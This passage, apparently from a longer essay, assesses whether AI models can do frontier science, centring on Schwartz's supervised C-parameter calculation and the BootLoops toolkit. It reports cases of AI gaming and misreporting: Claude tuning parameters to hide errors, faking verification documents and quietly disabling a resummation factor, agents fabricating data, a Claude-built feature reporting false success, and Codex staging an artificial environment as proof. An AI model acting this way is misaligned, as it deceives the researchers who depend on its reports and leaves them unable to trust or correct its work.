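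This reply helps Schwartz less than it seems to, because a model may still be able to solve a puzzle that depends on trained judgement. Language models train on an enormous number of worked examples, and they may be particularly good at seeing how a new problem resembles an old one. When agents adapted a five-dimensional black-hole calculation to four dimensions in *TheoPhysEval*, they did what Kuhn says students learn to do.

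Whether Kuhn's objection succeeds probably depends on the field. Collins and Thorne call molecular biology "hypernormal" because researchers there agree on procedures by the end of a PhD. Progress then consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles, and only time and resources limit it. They see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to this work. In most normal science, they argue, researchers still disagree about assumptions and methods and settle their differences largely by talking. They think hypernormal science covers only a subset of fields, though "perhaps an increasingly large" one.

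### Collins's argument about communities

Collins went further in September 2026, days after OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem. Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, begins with BACON, a program that rediscovered one of Kepler's laws decades ago. Simon had helped to develop it. BACON looked for a combination of two quantities that stays constant. If they rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. For a planet's distance from the Sun, D (with the Earth's distance as 1), and its period in years, P, three steps are enough:

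| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant. But to get values for D and P, somebody must first assume that the planets circle the Sun and turn angles in the night sky into distances. Collins objects that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the law.

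Collins argues that computers can make real discoveries in a "closed space", such as chess, mathematics or protein folding, where people have already agreed on the data or the rules. Elsewhere, scientists have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. They learn to do so by joining a group of specialists and absorbing its way of talking, much as a child learns English by living among English speakers. Language models imitate this by analysing what people have written, but specialists at the frontier work much of it out in conversation before they publish. The magazine's summary adds that a scientific community has to invent new language for unforeseen problems, and that AI "can never make a genuine scientific discovery" without involvement with practising scientists.

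This is a much stronger claim than Schwartz's, which concerns only current models and allows that a specialist could bridge the gap. Collins's claim would apply even to a far more capable model if that model learned only from text. The word "never" comes from the summary, but when Collins asks in his own text whether anyone can yet build a machine that fully mimics human intelligence, he answers "Not yet". He and Thorne also accept that unforeseen developments could overturn their arguments.

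Collins explains AI models' successes as well as their failures. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a modified version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a game show with three doors. Later models solved it. Collins and Thorne argue that they succeeded because people had since written about the modified version, not because models reasoned better. Collins and Thorne then made up a new version, which a panel of models answered very differently from a panel of people, and predicted that models would soon catch up for the same reason. This explanation may be right, but the theory is hard to test if a later success counts as confirmation. Problems without a published solution are a better test, and GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 in *TheoPhysEval* without web access. It can't have copied those answers from the literature, though most of the problems needed only known methods.

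In a case from the summer of 2026, the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi were stuck on a mathematical question about jamming, in which a disordered system suddenly turns rigid. Lee (2026) reports in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* that they asked Claude for a solution and got a proof with many errors but a promising approach. They pursued it and found a surprisingly simple answer. A model outside the community had supplied an idea that two of its leading members had missed, though it took both of them to turn the idea into a result. The case counts against the view that models have nothing to offer experts at the frontier. It doesn't count against Collins's claim about new language, because the problem already existed in the physicists' language.

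Part of that claim may be true by definition. Collins prefers to say that Kepler's laws were "established" rather than discovered. If a discovery requires a community to accept it, no outsider can make one alone, whether human or machine. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored it until 1900. By this definition, Mendel had made no discovery when he died, though he had certainly contributed something. For research, the important question is whether a model can propose a concept that scientists then adopt. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (June 2025) found no conceptual discovery by a language model. Mathematicians have since credited models with new ideas, but an idea can complete a proof without yet being a term that a field uses.

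Collins's emphasis on conversation suggests a test. He and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues as part of spoken discourse. A research group could give a model its messages and meeting transcripts, then ask it which new papers deserve attention. If the model chose as the group's members do, a written record of their conversation would be enough for this task, and models would lack only access to such records. If it still chose badly, Collins's case would be stronger.

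*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that language models cannot make the creative leap from a surprising fact to a new hypothesis about its cause. It attributes Einstein's leaps to thought experiments grounded in physical sensation and doesn't mention belonging to a group. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* describes a possible remedy, a simulated world in which an agent can intervene and watch what happens. If that worked, it would count against Collins, because the agent would have made such leaps without belonging to a community.

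### What scientists report

Surveys of working scientists suggest that checking ideas is often the most demanding part of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and its partners, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini model and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

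*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) gives more detail from the same survey of 637 American and British researchers. The backlog was growing for 41%, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. Nearly half spent more than a quarter of the time they saved verifying the AI's output, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours. In a laboratory science, checking a model's prediction may mean doing the experiment itself.

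This fits the second premise, since a hypothesis can be clear and still take months to test. But the survey records what scientists believe about their own work, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, so a long queue of them could reflect either too little laboratory capacity to test good ideas or a failure of judgement that lets mediocre ones accumulate. About half the respondents also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which could mean that they are already choosing questions to suit the tool.

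Usage data also support this. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, researchers used Claude on the fifth of tasks where AI is in theory most capable two to four times as much as the working time they spend on those tasks would predict. They hardly used it on the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. This fits poorly with Schwartz's picture of scientists bringing models the wrong kind of problem, because many evidently bring suitable ones. But the sessions don't show what scientists never tried or had given up trying.

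### Reproducing 30 physics papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) tested agents on a task that falls between an exam question and open research. Each agent received a published physics paper and was asked to write code from scratch to reproduce its numerical results. The 30 papers came from 11 subfields. Specialists at Peking University had reproduced the results first, so the graders had reliable answers that the agents couldn't see.

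The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method and 92% for following instructions, but only 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. Accurate data counted for 60% of the total and code for 30%, with 5% for each of the others, so its overall score was

0.05 × 78 + 0.30 × 43 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.05 × 92 = 34%

No agent scored above 90% on all four measures for any paper.

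Some of the failures came from details the papers left out. Authors often don't fully explain how they started a calculation, how finely they divided space or when they stopped. The agents tended to fill these gaps with the most common choice, whether or not it suited the paper. They also replaced old conventions with modern ones. One older paper on the force between quarks described the quarks by their mass. The agent switched to κ (kappa), a parameter used in modern software, and then misread the paper's k as κ, although k stood for something else. Qiu and colleagues chose papers for their detailed, self-contained methods, so ordinary papers probably leave out more.

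Agents also failed in ways unrelated to unstated conventions. They got signs wrong in formulas they had described correctly. In a nuclear physics task, one agent solved a simpler equation than the paper's. Its values for the size of the nucleus were reasonable, but some energy levels were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, where the tolerance was 0.5 million. Several agents made up data when their simulations failed, though their instructions forbade it. The 34% therefore reflects a mixture of poor judgement, careless execution and fabrication.

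The scores are also old by the standards of the field. In *AI Is Bad at Physics*, the blogger fessus objected that GPT-5.3 was already behind the best models and that the prompts were too bare to get the most out of it. The difference between the 34% and the 92% that GPT-6 Astra scored without web access on the fully stated problems in *TheoPhysEval* does not isolate the effect of what the papers left out, because the model also changed and the work went from running large simulations to calculating a few definite quantities.

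### How much of science is "most"?

Neither the Google study nor PRBench can establish that most research lacks a checkable form. Codreanu and colleagues asked scientists about time and bottlenecks, not about what share of their problems had a complete statement and a test that was easy to run. Qiu and colleagues picked papers with numerical results that specialists could reproduce, which excludes most of the doubtful cases. Estimating the share would require taking a random sample of projects from many fields and asking specialists whether anyone could have written down the problem and its test at the outset. Physics would be a poor guide to other fields because, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Physics Envy* points out, its mathematical structure allows more productive calculation than any other science.

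The answer also depends on what one counts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports an estimate that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, and that they rank generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. If a model did all the analysis instantly and perfectly, the other 72.4% of the work would remain, so research would go only about 1.4 times as fast. Measured by hours worked, most of a project could consist of checkable steps that suit a model very well, and the project could still be worthless because of one bad decision at the beginning.

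## A model supervised like a graduate student

Schwartz formed his view of what models lack by supervising one, Claude Opus 4.5, through a real calculation in theoretical physics during the last two weeks of December 2025. His March essay, *Vibe physics*, describes the work. He got a publishable paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, but he had to find a long list of errors himself.

### The calculation

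When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter describes the shape of that spray with a single number. Physicists work out how the particles' momentum is shared among three perpendicular directions, as three shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ that add up to 1, and combine them:

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

If all the particles fly along one line, the shares are 1, 0 and 0, and C is 0. If they fly out evenly in all directions, each share is a third and C is 1. Three particles always lie in a plane, because their momenta have to cancel, so one share is zero. The other two add up to 1, so their product is at most 1/4 and C is at most 3/4. C reaches 3/4 when the three particles have equal energies and fly out 120 degrees apart. It can exceed 3/4 only if the collision produces a fourth particle.

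The theory's simplest approximation allows only three particles, so the predicted distribution drops suddenly to zero at C = 3/4. The next approximation adds a fourth particle, and its prediction grows without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above, like the square of the logarithm of C − 3/4. That square is about 21 when C is 0.01 above 3/4 and about 85 when it is 0.0001 above. Physicists call the point C = 3/4 a Sudakov shoulder.

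Resummation solves this by adding up the largest terms from every order of approximation at once. The series 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … shows why this can work. At x = 10 the first terms grow quickly in size (1, −10, 50, −167), but the whole series adds up to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005.

Schwartz wanted a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He had already helped develop the method for two related measures of a collision's shape, as he explains in the paper from the experiment, Schwartz (2026), *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*. Applying it to the C-parameter required some new ingredients, but he knew what a finished calculation should look like.

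### How Schwartz organised the work

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude Code text prompts, without editing any files or pasting in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if he had also obtained those through text prompts.

Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drew up a plan, and Schwartz had them merge the best parts into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the tasks one at a time and summarized each in a separate file, so it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them in context. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours.

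The project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts, about 40 hours of computing for simulations and 36 million tokens, of which Claude wrote 8.6 million. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising, all within two weeks. An adviser who meets a student for an hour a week spends about as long in a year. Schwartz also counts 51,248 messages, around 900 for every hour of supervision, so he can't have typed most of them. They presumably include the agent's exchanges with its tools.

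Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. Three to five months is six to 11 times as long as the two weeks it took with AI, so his claim of a tenfold speed-up is near the top of his own range. Nobody did the calculation without AI for comparison.

### The errors and what it took to find them

Finding some errors required no physics. Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage after seven of the 14 tasks in the first, which Schwartz could notice just by counting the tasks. When he told Claude to compare the draft with its notes file by file, it often found formulas that didn't match.

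By the third day Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The draft soon looked professional, and its curves agreed with the simulated collisions. Then Schwartz read it closely and questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3. Claude answered that it had been masking the problem by adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the mistake. A logarithm of 3 does appear in the final paper, where it comes from the 120-degree angles between the particles, so a reader had to know where such a term belongs to be suspicious of this one.

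The plot with uncertainty bands was worse. Physicists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying several energy scales that the calculation does not fix and seeing how far the curve moves. Schwartz had asked Claude to vary three scales, those of the initial collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Claude dropped the first variation because it made the band too wide, and then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The result looked just as a physicist would hope, and Schwartz decided he would have to check every step himself.

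He also asked Claude to verify that its formulas agreed with the known result at a lower order of approximation, and Claude produced several "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In the computer code for a more precise version of the calculation, Claude set the factor that does the resumming to 1, which left the original formula unchanged. Schwartz found this only after hours of debugging.

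According to one draft, any low-energy particle raises C in direct proportion to its energy. The correct formula depends on the square of the particle's momentum out of the plane of the other three, so a particle that stays in the plane doesn't raise C. Schwartz noticed that the setup seemed wrong and told Claude to start again. GPT eventually solved the integral, and Claude added the solution to the paper.

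The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which the rest of the paper depends. A factorization formula splits a prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, here the initial collision, the three jets and the low-energy radiation. Claude had taken its description of the jets from a different physical system without changing it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the mistake at first. After spending hours confirming it, he told Claude in two sentences that this part was wrong and that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles, which Claude did.

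Getting the models to check one another helped, but not always. None of the three could deal with a leftover log(4π), which came from a standard convention for removing infinities.

Claude also didn't know which checks specialists normally make. Once Schwartz named one, Claude did it in about five minutes, while he thought a student might have needed two weeks. Each check exposed more bugs.

Schwartz wrote that Claude faked results and hoped he wouldn't notice. The false results are well documented, but he is guessing about the hope. A simpler explanation is that Claude was trying to produce curves that matched the simulation, and adjusting parameters is a quick way to get them.

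At least one small error got through all this checking. To find the largest value of C for three particles, Schwartz's paper differentiates only the numerator of a fraction and ignores the denominator, which also varies. The answer, 3/4, is still right because the formula is symmetric in the three particles.

### The graduate-student scale

Schwartz measured the models against the stages of a Harvard PhD in theoretical physics. First-year students mostly take courses. Second-year students begin research on well-defined projects that are sure to succeed and whose steps their adviser can check. These are often follow-ups to earlier papers. More advanced students work on open-ended problems. Schwartz thought models had passed the first stage around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any course at Harvard. He chose the C-parameter as a test of the second stage.

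Claude passed, in that it produced a correct paper under close supervision, though one project is not much to base a grade on. The scale also doesn't measure how a model fails. Schwartz pointed out that he would have had to check everything in a new student's first project too, but no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

Schwartz reasoned that if a model couldn't do a second-year project, it certainly couldn't do an advanced one. This is sensible for students, who need the earlier skills for the later work, but less safe for models, which have difficulty with different tasks. Claude could do an unfamiliar check in five minutes but kept returning to textbook conventions after Schwartz had made it write down the ones he wanted.

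Other physicists have graded models differently. *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026), published five months after Schwartz's experiment, describes a test on new problems in modified theories of gravity. A leading model with access to algebra software solved most of them, and the researchers rated it at the level of a first-year student. It needed worked examples, not just an abstract description of the method. The lower grade may reflect the task or the way the researchers ran the model as much as its ability.

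### How other physicists reacted

Schwartz reports receiving many emails and invitations after the paper appeared in January. In *The final few feet*, Duraisamy wrote that physics colleagues had confirmed the result was real. He thought the experiment showed that AI can bring an expert close to solving a problem, but that the last part still takes hours of expert checking that no agent can yet replace. He added the qualifier "in his problem" because he thought the calculation was of a special kind.

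Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, was more sceptical. He remarked that Schwartz was "not exactly unbiased", having used an essay on Anthropic's website to recommend a $20 subscription. He also thought AI tools work best in areas people have already explored. One of his colleagues had found them much less effective on little-explored problems in higher dimensions.

The C-parameter calculation can't settle this doubt. It produced a new factorization theorem, but the theorem extends a framework Schwartz had helped develop, and Claude had the earlier papers to work from. An anonymous commenter on Natelson's post asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before he found one that worked. Schwartz presents the C-parameter problem as a deliberate choice, but he also says most of the ambitious problems he was trying by March failed, and he doesn't describe those in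 the same detail.

Matthew Foster raised a different objection in the comments. Many advances in twentieth-century physics came from simplified models with effectively zero or one dimension, which physicists could solve, but useful models of many other systems probably need two or more. Another commenter illustrated the difficulty with a standard problem about electrons on a grid. With three particles, a computer has to handle a table of about 300 rows and 300 columns, but with 27 it would need about 10²² of each. Foster argues that no ordinary computer can do this by brute force, whether a person or an AI is running it. An AI might still find a shortcut, but the C-parameter experiment offers no evidence that it would.

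### What had changed by October

Schwartz was enthusiastic about this way of working in March, but in October he remembered it as an ordeal. According to DeepTech, he still compared Opus 4.5 to a very able graduate student who worked 20 times as fast, but he recalled having to correct its writing sentence by sentence and repeatedly pull it back from side issues and dead ends. He had come to think it was wrong to treat the model as a student. By the summer he was choosing problems to suit Claude and treating it "like the collaborator it actually is", a phrase Zinner quotes from the essay.

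The newer models still had faults. Claude declared work finished too early, worked through long calculations when it should have built a new tool, and gave unreliable estimates of how long a calculation would take. Zinner describes how Schwartz gradually learned to tell whether a calculation was getting anywhere, and when to leave Claude alone or push it to find a better method. DeepTech gives an example from the summer, when Claude tended to stay with the easiest integrals, those whose answers involve only logarithms and similar functions. When Schwartz pushed it to try elliptic functions, which are much harder, it extended its programs to handle them within weeks.

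Other physicists saw similar behaviour. Sous had helped to show that models score close to the maximum on physics benchmarks, but in September he wrote in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that in a research project they still drift, forget results they have already established and often struggle to find the next worthwhile step.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) documents how Nguyen supervised Claude Code through 57 sessions over 12 working days while it wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. He could compare the program with an established one, and he recorded 15 problems that needed correcting. The agent dealt with ten alone by running tests until its numbers agreed. But it spent 33 of the 57 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics.

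### Mismatch or unreliability

Schwartz's argument depends on these faults coming from a mismatch rather than from general unreliability, which would persist across problems. The C-parameter experiment gives this limited support. He picked that problem because it was well defined and he could check every step. It was already close to the kind he now says suits models, yet Claude still invented results.

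One can reply that the goal was definite but the checks along the way were weak. A curve can agree with a simulation for bad reasons, and the person who could tell the difference needed hours to do it. It is much harder to cheat on a strict numerical test. In his later work, Schwartz accepts a formula for an integral only if it agrees with an independent calculation to at least 30 digits, at points not used to derive it, and nobody can achieve that by adjusting a parameter. This reply saves part of the argument, but the strict test only keeps an unreliable model's errors out of the results and doesn't make the model's own reports more trustworthy.

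Models also give false reports in ordinary programming, a task that suits them as well as any. Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, describes a feature on his website, built with Claude Code, that was meant to notify search engines about changed pages. The feature reported how many pages it had submitted, but the search service had rejected every one. He later found that three features from the same quarter had this defect. A quick look at the service's replies would have exposed the error, so a lack of easy checks can't explain it.

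Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a more alarming case from 2025. Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug, and then to prove it had found the right one. Codex made a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried this by hand, he discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure. This case is less clear than Leth's because the program had no tests for that bug. Luu adds that Codex's next suggestion was correct and that using Codex still saved him a lot of time.

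Tests in physics suggest that different errors have different causes. *PHYRD* compares models with and without computational tools, and finds that tools greatly reduce calculation errors but leave conceptual errors at about the same level. A better harness can therefore fix many calculation errors, as one would expect if the problem lay partly in how people connect models to their work. Conceptual errors look more like a defect in the models, and one that is shrinking. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tests models on quantum field theory, Schwartz's own subject. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 85% and the later Opus 5.5 averages 99%, and conceptual errors, the main kind in weaker models, are uncommon in stronger ones. Even the strong models sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question requires, much as Claude did with the jets.

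The best evidence for a mismatch is how little Schwartz had to say to correct the factorization formula. Claude could already derive the new jet function, and two sentences got it to do so. But those sentences contained the diagnosis, which had taken an expert hours. Nguyen's case is similar. He asked the agent to reconsider one of its basic choices, and it couldn't. It redesigned the program only after he supplied the missing idea, which was about how a pattern in the distribution of galaxies blurs by different amounts in different directions. The agent could do the work, since it used the idea as soon as it had it, but even with a direct hint it couldn't see that it needed the idea. A scientist who has to recognize this for the agent has already done the hardest part.

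## Schwartz's remedy: choose problems that suit the model

Schwartz's remedy is to pick problems in which the idea an expert would have to supply is already in print somewhere, and in which a computer can test the answer. These are his Claude-shaped problems. If people used the name only after a model had succeeded, it would explain nothing, so they need to be able to recognise such a problem beforehand. DeepTech's account of the essay and the paper on BootLoops together suggest four marks:

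- A field is stuck on the question.
- An exact method for it exists in another field, often mathematics, physics or computer science, and hardly anyone in the stuck field knows about it.
- Applying the method takes a lot of programming.
- The answer is easy to check.

These marks describe a typical case, and a problem can lack one of them. The nine-loop problem, for instance, needed nothing from another field.

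Spotting these problems is also harder than it looks from the list. According to DeepTech, Schwartz and 19 collaborators started from about 400 candidates and finished 36 manuscripts in three months. Scientists can usually tell whether their own field is stuck and whether an answer would be easy to check, but they don't know distant fields well enough to easily tell whether one of them has the right method. Schwartz thinks a model helps most with that last question.

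### Why breadth gives a model the advantage

If science consisted of 200 specialities, there would be 200 × 199, or 39,800, ways to combine a method from one with a question from another. A researcher who had mastered two specialities could judge two of these combinations, one in each direction, while a model with a working knowledge of all 200 could consider every one. The model wouldn't have to be the best expert in either field, because the method and the question would already exist.

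Search engines can miss connections between fields because fields give different names to the same mathematics. A biologist who searches for "marginal likelihood" won't find papers on "Feynman integrals", although the two can have the same form. A model trained on both literatures might detect the resemblance.

People have found such connections without AI. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

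In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz describes this kind of work as filling in the "convex hull" of scientific knowledge. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region containing them and every straight line between them. If each point is an existing result, this work fills the space between results without extending the outer boundary. Schwartz accepts this limit and adds that no single ingredient of BootLoops is new.

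It is hard to tell how much of this a model discovers and how much it remembers. DeepTech reports that Claude told Schwartz about the link between Feynman integrals and an integral that statisticians use to compare theories. But Schwartz's paper cites three mathematicians who computed such statistical integrals exactly for small models in 2009, and Claude may have learned from their work. A scientist who needs the method benefits either way, but the difference matters more for predicting what models could do where nobody has written anything relevant.

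### How BootLoops divides the work

BootLoops supplies programs for this kind of problem. In Schwartz's design, a person sets the target and the standard of proof, the model plans the calculation and writes or runs programs, and the programs compute every number. A correct program avoids the errors that a language model can make in any digit when it writes out a 40-digit number by predicting text.

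Schwartz concludes that "no result rests on the model's judgment". This is a little too strong, because AI wrote everything in BootLoops except the public packages it builds on, so a model's mistake can remain in the code as a bug. For that reason, the toolkit includes some programs that compute the same thing with separate code. Its instructions also tell the model to test a method on problems with planted answers before using it on real data, because a search program that misses a planted solution can't be trusted when it reports that no solution exists.

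Schwartz groups the toolkit's work into four kinds of computation:

| Kind of computation | What the programs produce | Example of a use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrals from particle physics and related fields | An exact formula | Predicting the outcome of particle collisions |
| Evidence integrals | An exact fraction, or a range that certainly contains the value | Deciding which family tree best explains some DNA |
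| Enumeration and proof | A complete list of cases, or a proof that no solution of a certain kind exists | Finding the best cut-offs for Medicare's star ratings |
| Ball arithmetic | A number with a guaranteed limit on its error | Deciding whether a place meets the US ozone standard |

One example of enumeration comes from Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare turns quality scores into star ratings by choosing cut-offs that make the scores within each rating as similar as possible. The usual software can stop at a set of cut-offs that isn't the best one. A method from 1958 covers every possible set, so its result is provably the best.

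Ball arithmetic stores each number as a range and widens the range whenever rounding could introduce an error. Schwartz illustrates the need for it with a sequence that starts with 2 and −4 and calculates each later number from the previous two:

next = 111 − 1130/(last) + 3000/(last × one before)

The hundredth step of this sequence is about 6.00000002. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives exactly 100, because a rounding error grows about seventeenfold at every step, and it gives no warning that the answer is wrong. Ball arithmetic with the same number of digits gives an infinitely wide range, which shows that no digit is reliable. The BootLoops program then repeats the calculation with more digits until it can guarantee as many correct digits as the user asked for.

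Claude adds programs to the collection as problems require them. It has ported public programs that needed Mathematica, a commercial package, so that they run on free software and a model can read and change every part. It has upgraded programs that reached their limits in the middle of a problem. It has also written programs for methods that existed only in papers, and invented methods where it found no suitable one. It wrote about 100 new programs for particle-physics integrals alone. DeepTech reports that in an early test, Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce a result that had taken Schwartz several weeks to program for an old paper, and that it pointed out an inefficient step in the original work.

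New programs are often useful for other problems too. One program, Annihilator, finds equations that relate members of a family of integrals. Claude wrote it for particle physics, and Schwartz has since used it for evolutionary trees and for a question about random walks that had been open since 1939. In the random-walk problem, it helped prove that the kind of exact formula people had been looking for does not exist in general.

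Goodtech's *Cessez d'apprendre Python* (2026) reports that BootLoops works with Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. Schwartz expects later models to be able to use it unchanged, which would partly answer the worry that a method fitted to one model may not suit the next. But Claude ran all the computations in his paper, so the paper doesn't test this.

### Why a person stays in charge

Schwartz contrasts BootLoops, which is meant for a model working under human supervision, with systems that aim at autonomous science. One such system, Robin, covers the steps from reading the literature to analysing experimental data and has proposed a drug for an eye disease. Schwartz describes BootLoops as a collection of tools that people would use if they knew about them.

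Supervision is necessary partly because some results can be checked more reliably than others. A program can test an exact formula for an integral very strictly, but a supposedly complete list is harder to verify because a bug may have made the program silently skip some cases. A person also has to choose the problem and decide what would count as solving it.

Schwartz adds that a model makes the tools easy to use even for people who don't fully understand them. This helps a biologist who needs a method from particle physics, but it also means the biologist can supervise less of the work. Schwartz caught Claude's errors in March because he knew the subject, but someone who doesn't know the method has to rely on the automatic tests to check a calculation.

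### How the central method works

The central method in BootLoops finds exact formulas for Feynman integrals. Physicists draw the contributions to a scattering amplitude as Feynman diagrams, and each diagram with a closed loop stands for an integral over the possible momenta of particles that appear and disappear during the collision. Calculating one of the hardest integrals can be enough for a PhD thesis, according to DeepTech.

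A computer can usually estimate such an integral to many digits for any particular masses and energies. But each estimate covers only one case and doesn't give the general formula. The bootstrap, which Claude also used for the nine-loop problem, can find that formula.

A much simpler integral shows the steps. Suppose we want a formula for

I(s) = ∫ dx / [(x + 1)(x + s)], with x running from 0 to infinity

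where s is some positive number.

1. **Find where the integral can be singular.** The formula can only misbehave at special values of s. The bottom of the fraction is zero at x = −1 and at x = −s, and both points lie outside the range of x. Something can go wrong only if −s reaches the end of the range, which happens at s = 0 or when s becomes infinite, or if the two points meet, which happens at s = 1.

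2. **List the functions that the answer may contain.** The logarithms log s and log|1 − s| misbehave only at those values. The structure of the fraction also shows that the answer has s − 1 underneath. The candidate is therefore [a log s + b log|1 − s| + c]/(s − 1), with three unknown coefficients. At s = 1 the integral has the ordinary value 1, so the top of the candidate has to go to zero there. This is impossible unless b and c are both 0, which leaves only a.

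3. **Compute the integral precisely at a chosen point.** At s = 2, a computer gives 0.693147180559945…

4. **Fit the remaining coefficient.** At s = 2 the candidate is a log 2. Since log 2 is 0.693147180559945…, a must be 1, and the formula is log s/(s − 1).

5. **Test the formula on digits not used in the fit.** At s = 3 the formula gives 0.549306144334055… A separate numerical calculation of the integral at s = 3 gives the same digits.

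Real Feynman integrals follow the same steps on a much larger scale. One program uses the diagram to find where the integral can be singular, and another lists the functions that fit. Logarithms and related functions are often enough. When they aren't, the answer may need elliptic functions, which first arose in calculating the length of an ellipse. *Elliptic leading singularities and canonical integrands* (2025) notes that elliptic functions are commonly needed for precise predictions involving heavy particles such as the top quark and the Higgs boson. Still harder integrals need functions from the geometry of higher-dimensional surfaces.

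Schwartz says that conditions like the one at s = 1 usually leave 100 to 1,000 coefficients unknown, though they often determine the whole answer for simpler functions. To calculate precise values, a program gives the particles in the diagram an extra mass large enough to make the integral easy. It then uses an equation describing how the value changes as the extra mass shrinks to zero.

The fit relies on algorithms that take several constants, each given to hundreds of digits, and either find whole-number multiples of them that add up to zero or show that any such multiples would have to exceed a certain size. Barrera, Dersy and colleagues, including Schwartz, described in *Analytic Regression of Feynman Integrals from High-Precision Numerical Sampling* (2025) how precise samples can reveal an exact answer if one already has some idea of which functions it contains.

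Precision matters because too many formulas match a number known to only a few digits. Both log 2 and the fraction 253/365 round to 0.69315 at five digits, but at six digits they are 0.693147 and 0.693151.

A fit can't work when an integral needs a combination of elliptic functions whose proportions change with the energy, because no fixed set of coefficients can describe that combination. BootLoops solves these integrals by following their differential equations from a point where the answer is known exactly.

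### The standard, and 30 integrals

Schwartz counts a Feynman integral as solved only if it meets three conditions, which he calls the BootLoops standard. It must have an explicit formula in which every constant is either familiar or written out as an integral. A program must be able to calculate the formula's value for any masses and energies, to any precision, without relying on the original numerical method. The formula must also agree with an independent calculation to at least 30 digits, at points that were not used to find it.

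Without the second condition, an agent could disguise the numerical method as a formula. The result would pass a test to any number of digits without teaching anyone anything.

Schwartz reports 30 integrals that meet the standard, from one to four loops. He found no earlier calculation in the literature for 15 of them. The other 15 were already known, and he says he used the published formulas only for a final comparison, in which all 15 agreed. He solved 24 of the 30 using fits and conditions of the kind described above, and the other six using the differential-equation method. DeepTech adds that, as far as Schwartz knows, nobody had previously solved an elliptic Feynman integral purely by bootstrap.

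The 15 known integrals are weaker evidence than the new ones of what Claude can work out for itself, because it may have seen the published answers in training. It can't have seen answers to the new ones unless Schwartz missed an earlier paper. For both sets, there is good evidence that the formulas are right, because anyone can run the programs and compare the digits.

### How digits guard against bluffing

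Counting the possible formulas shows why adjusting parameters, as Claude did in the C-parameter project, doesn't work when the result must match 30 digits. If a formula has five unknown whole-number coefficients, each between −100 and 100, then each has 201 possible values, so there are 201⁵, or about 3.3 × 10¹¹, possible formulas.

Assume that wrong formulas give values scattered without any pattern, so that each has about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of matching the true value to 30 digits. The expected number of wrong formulas that match is then

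3.3 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻³⁰ = 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁹

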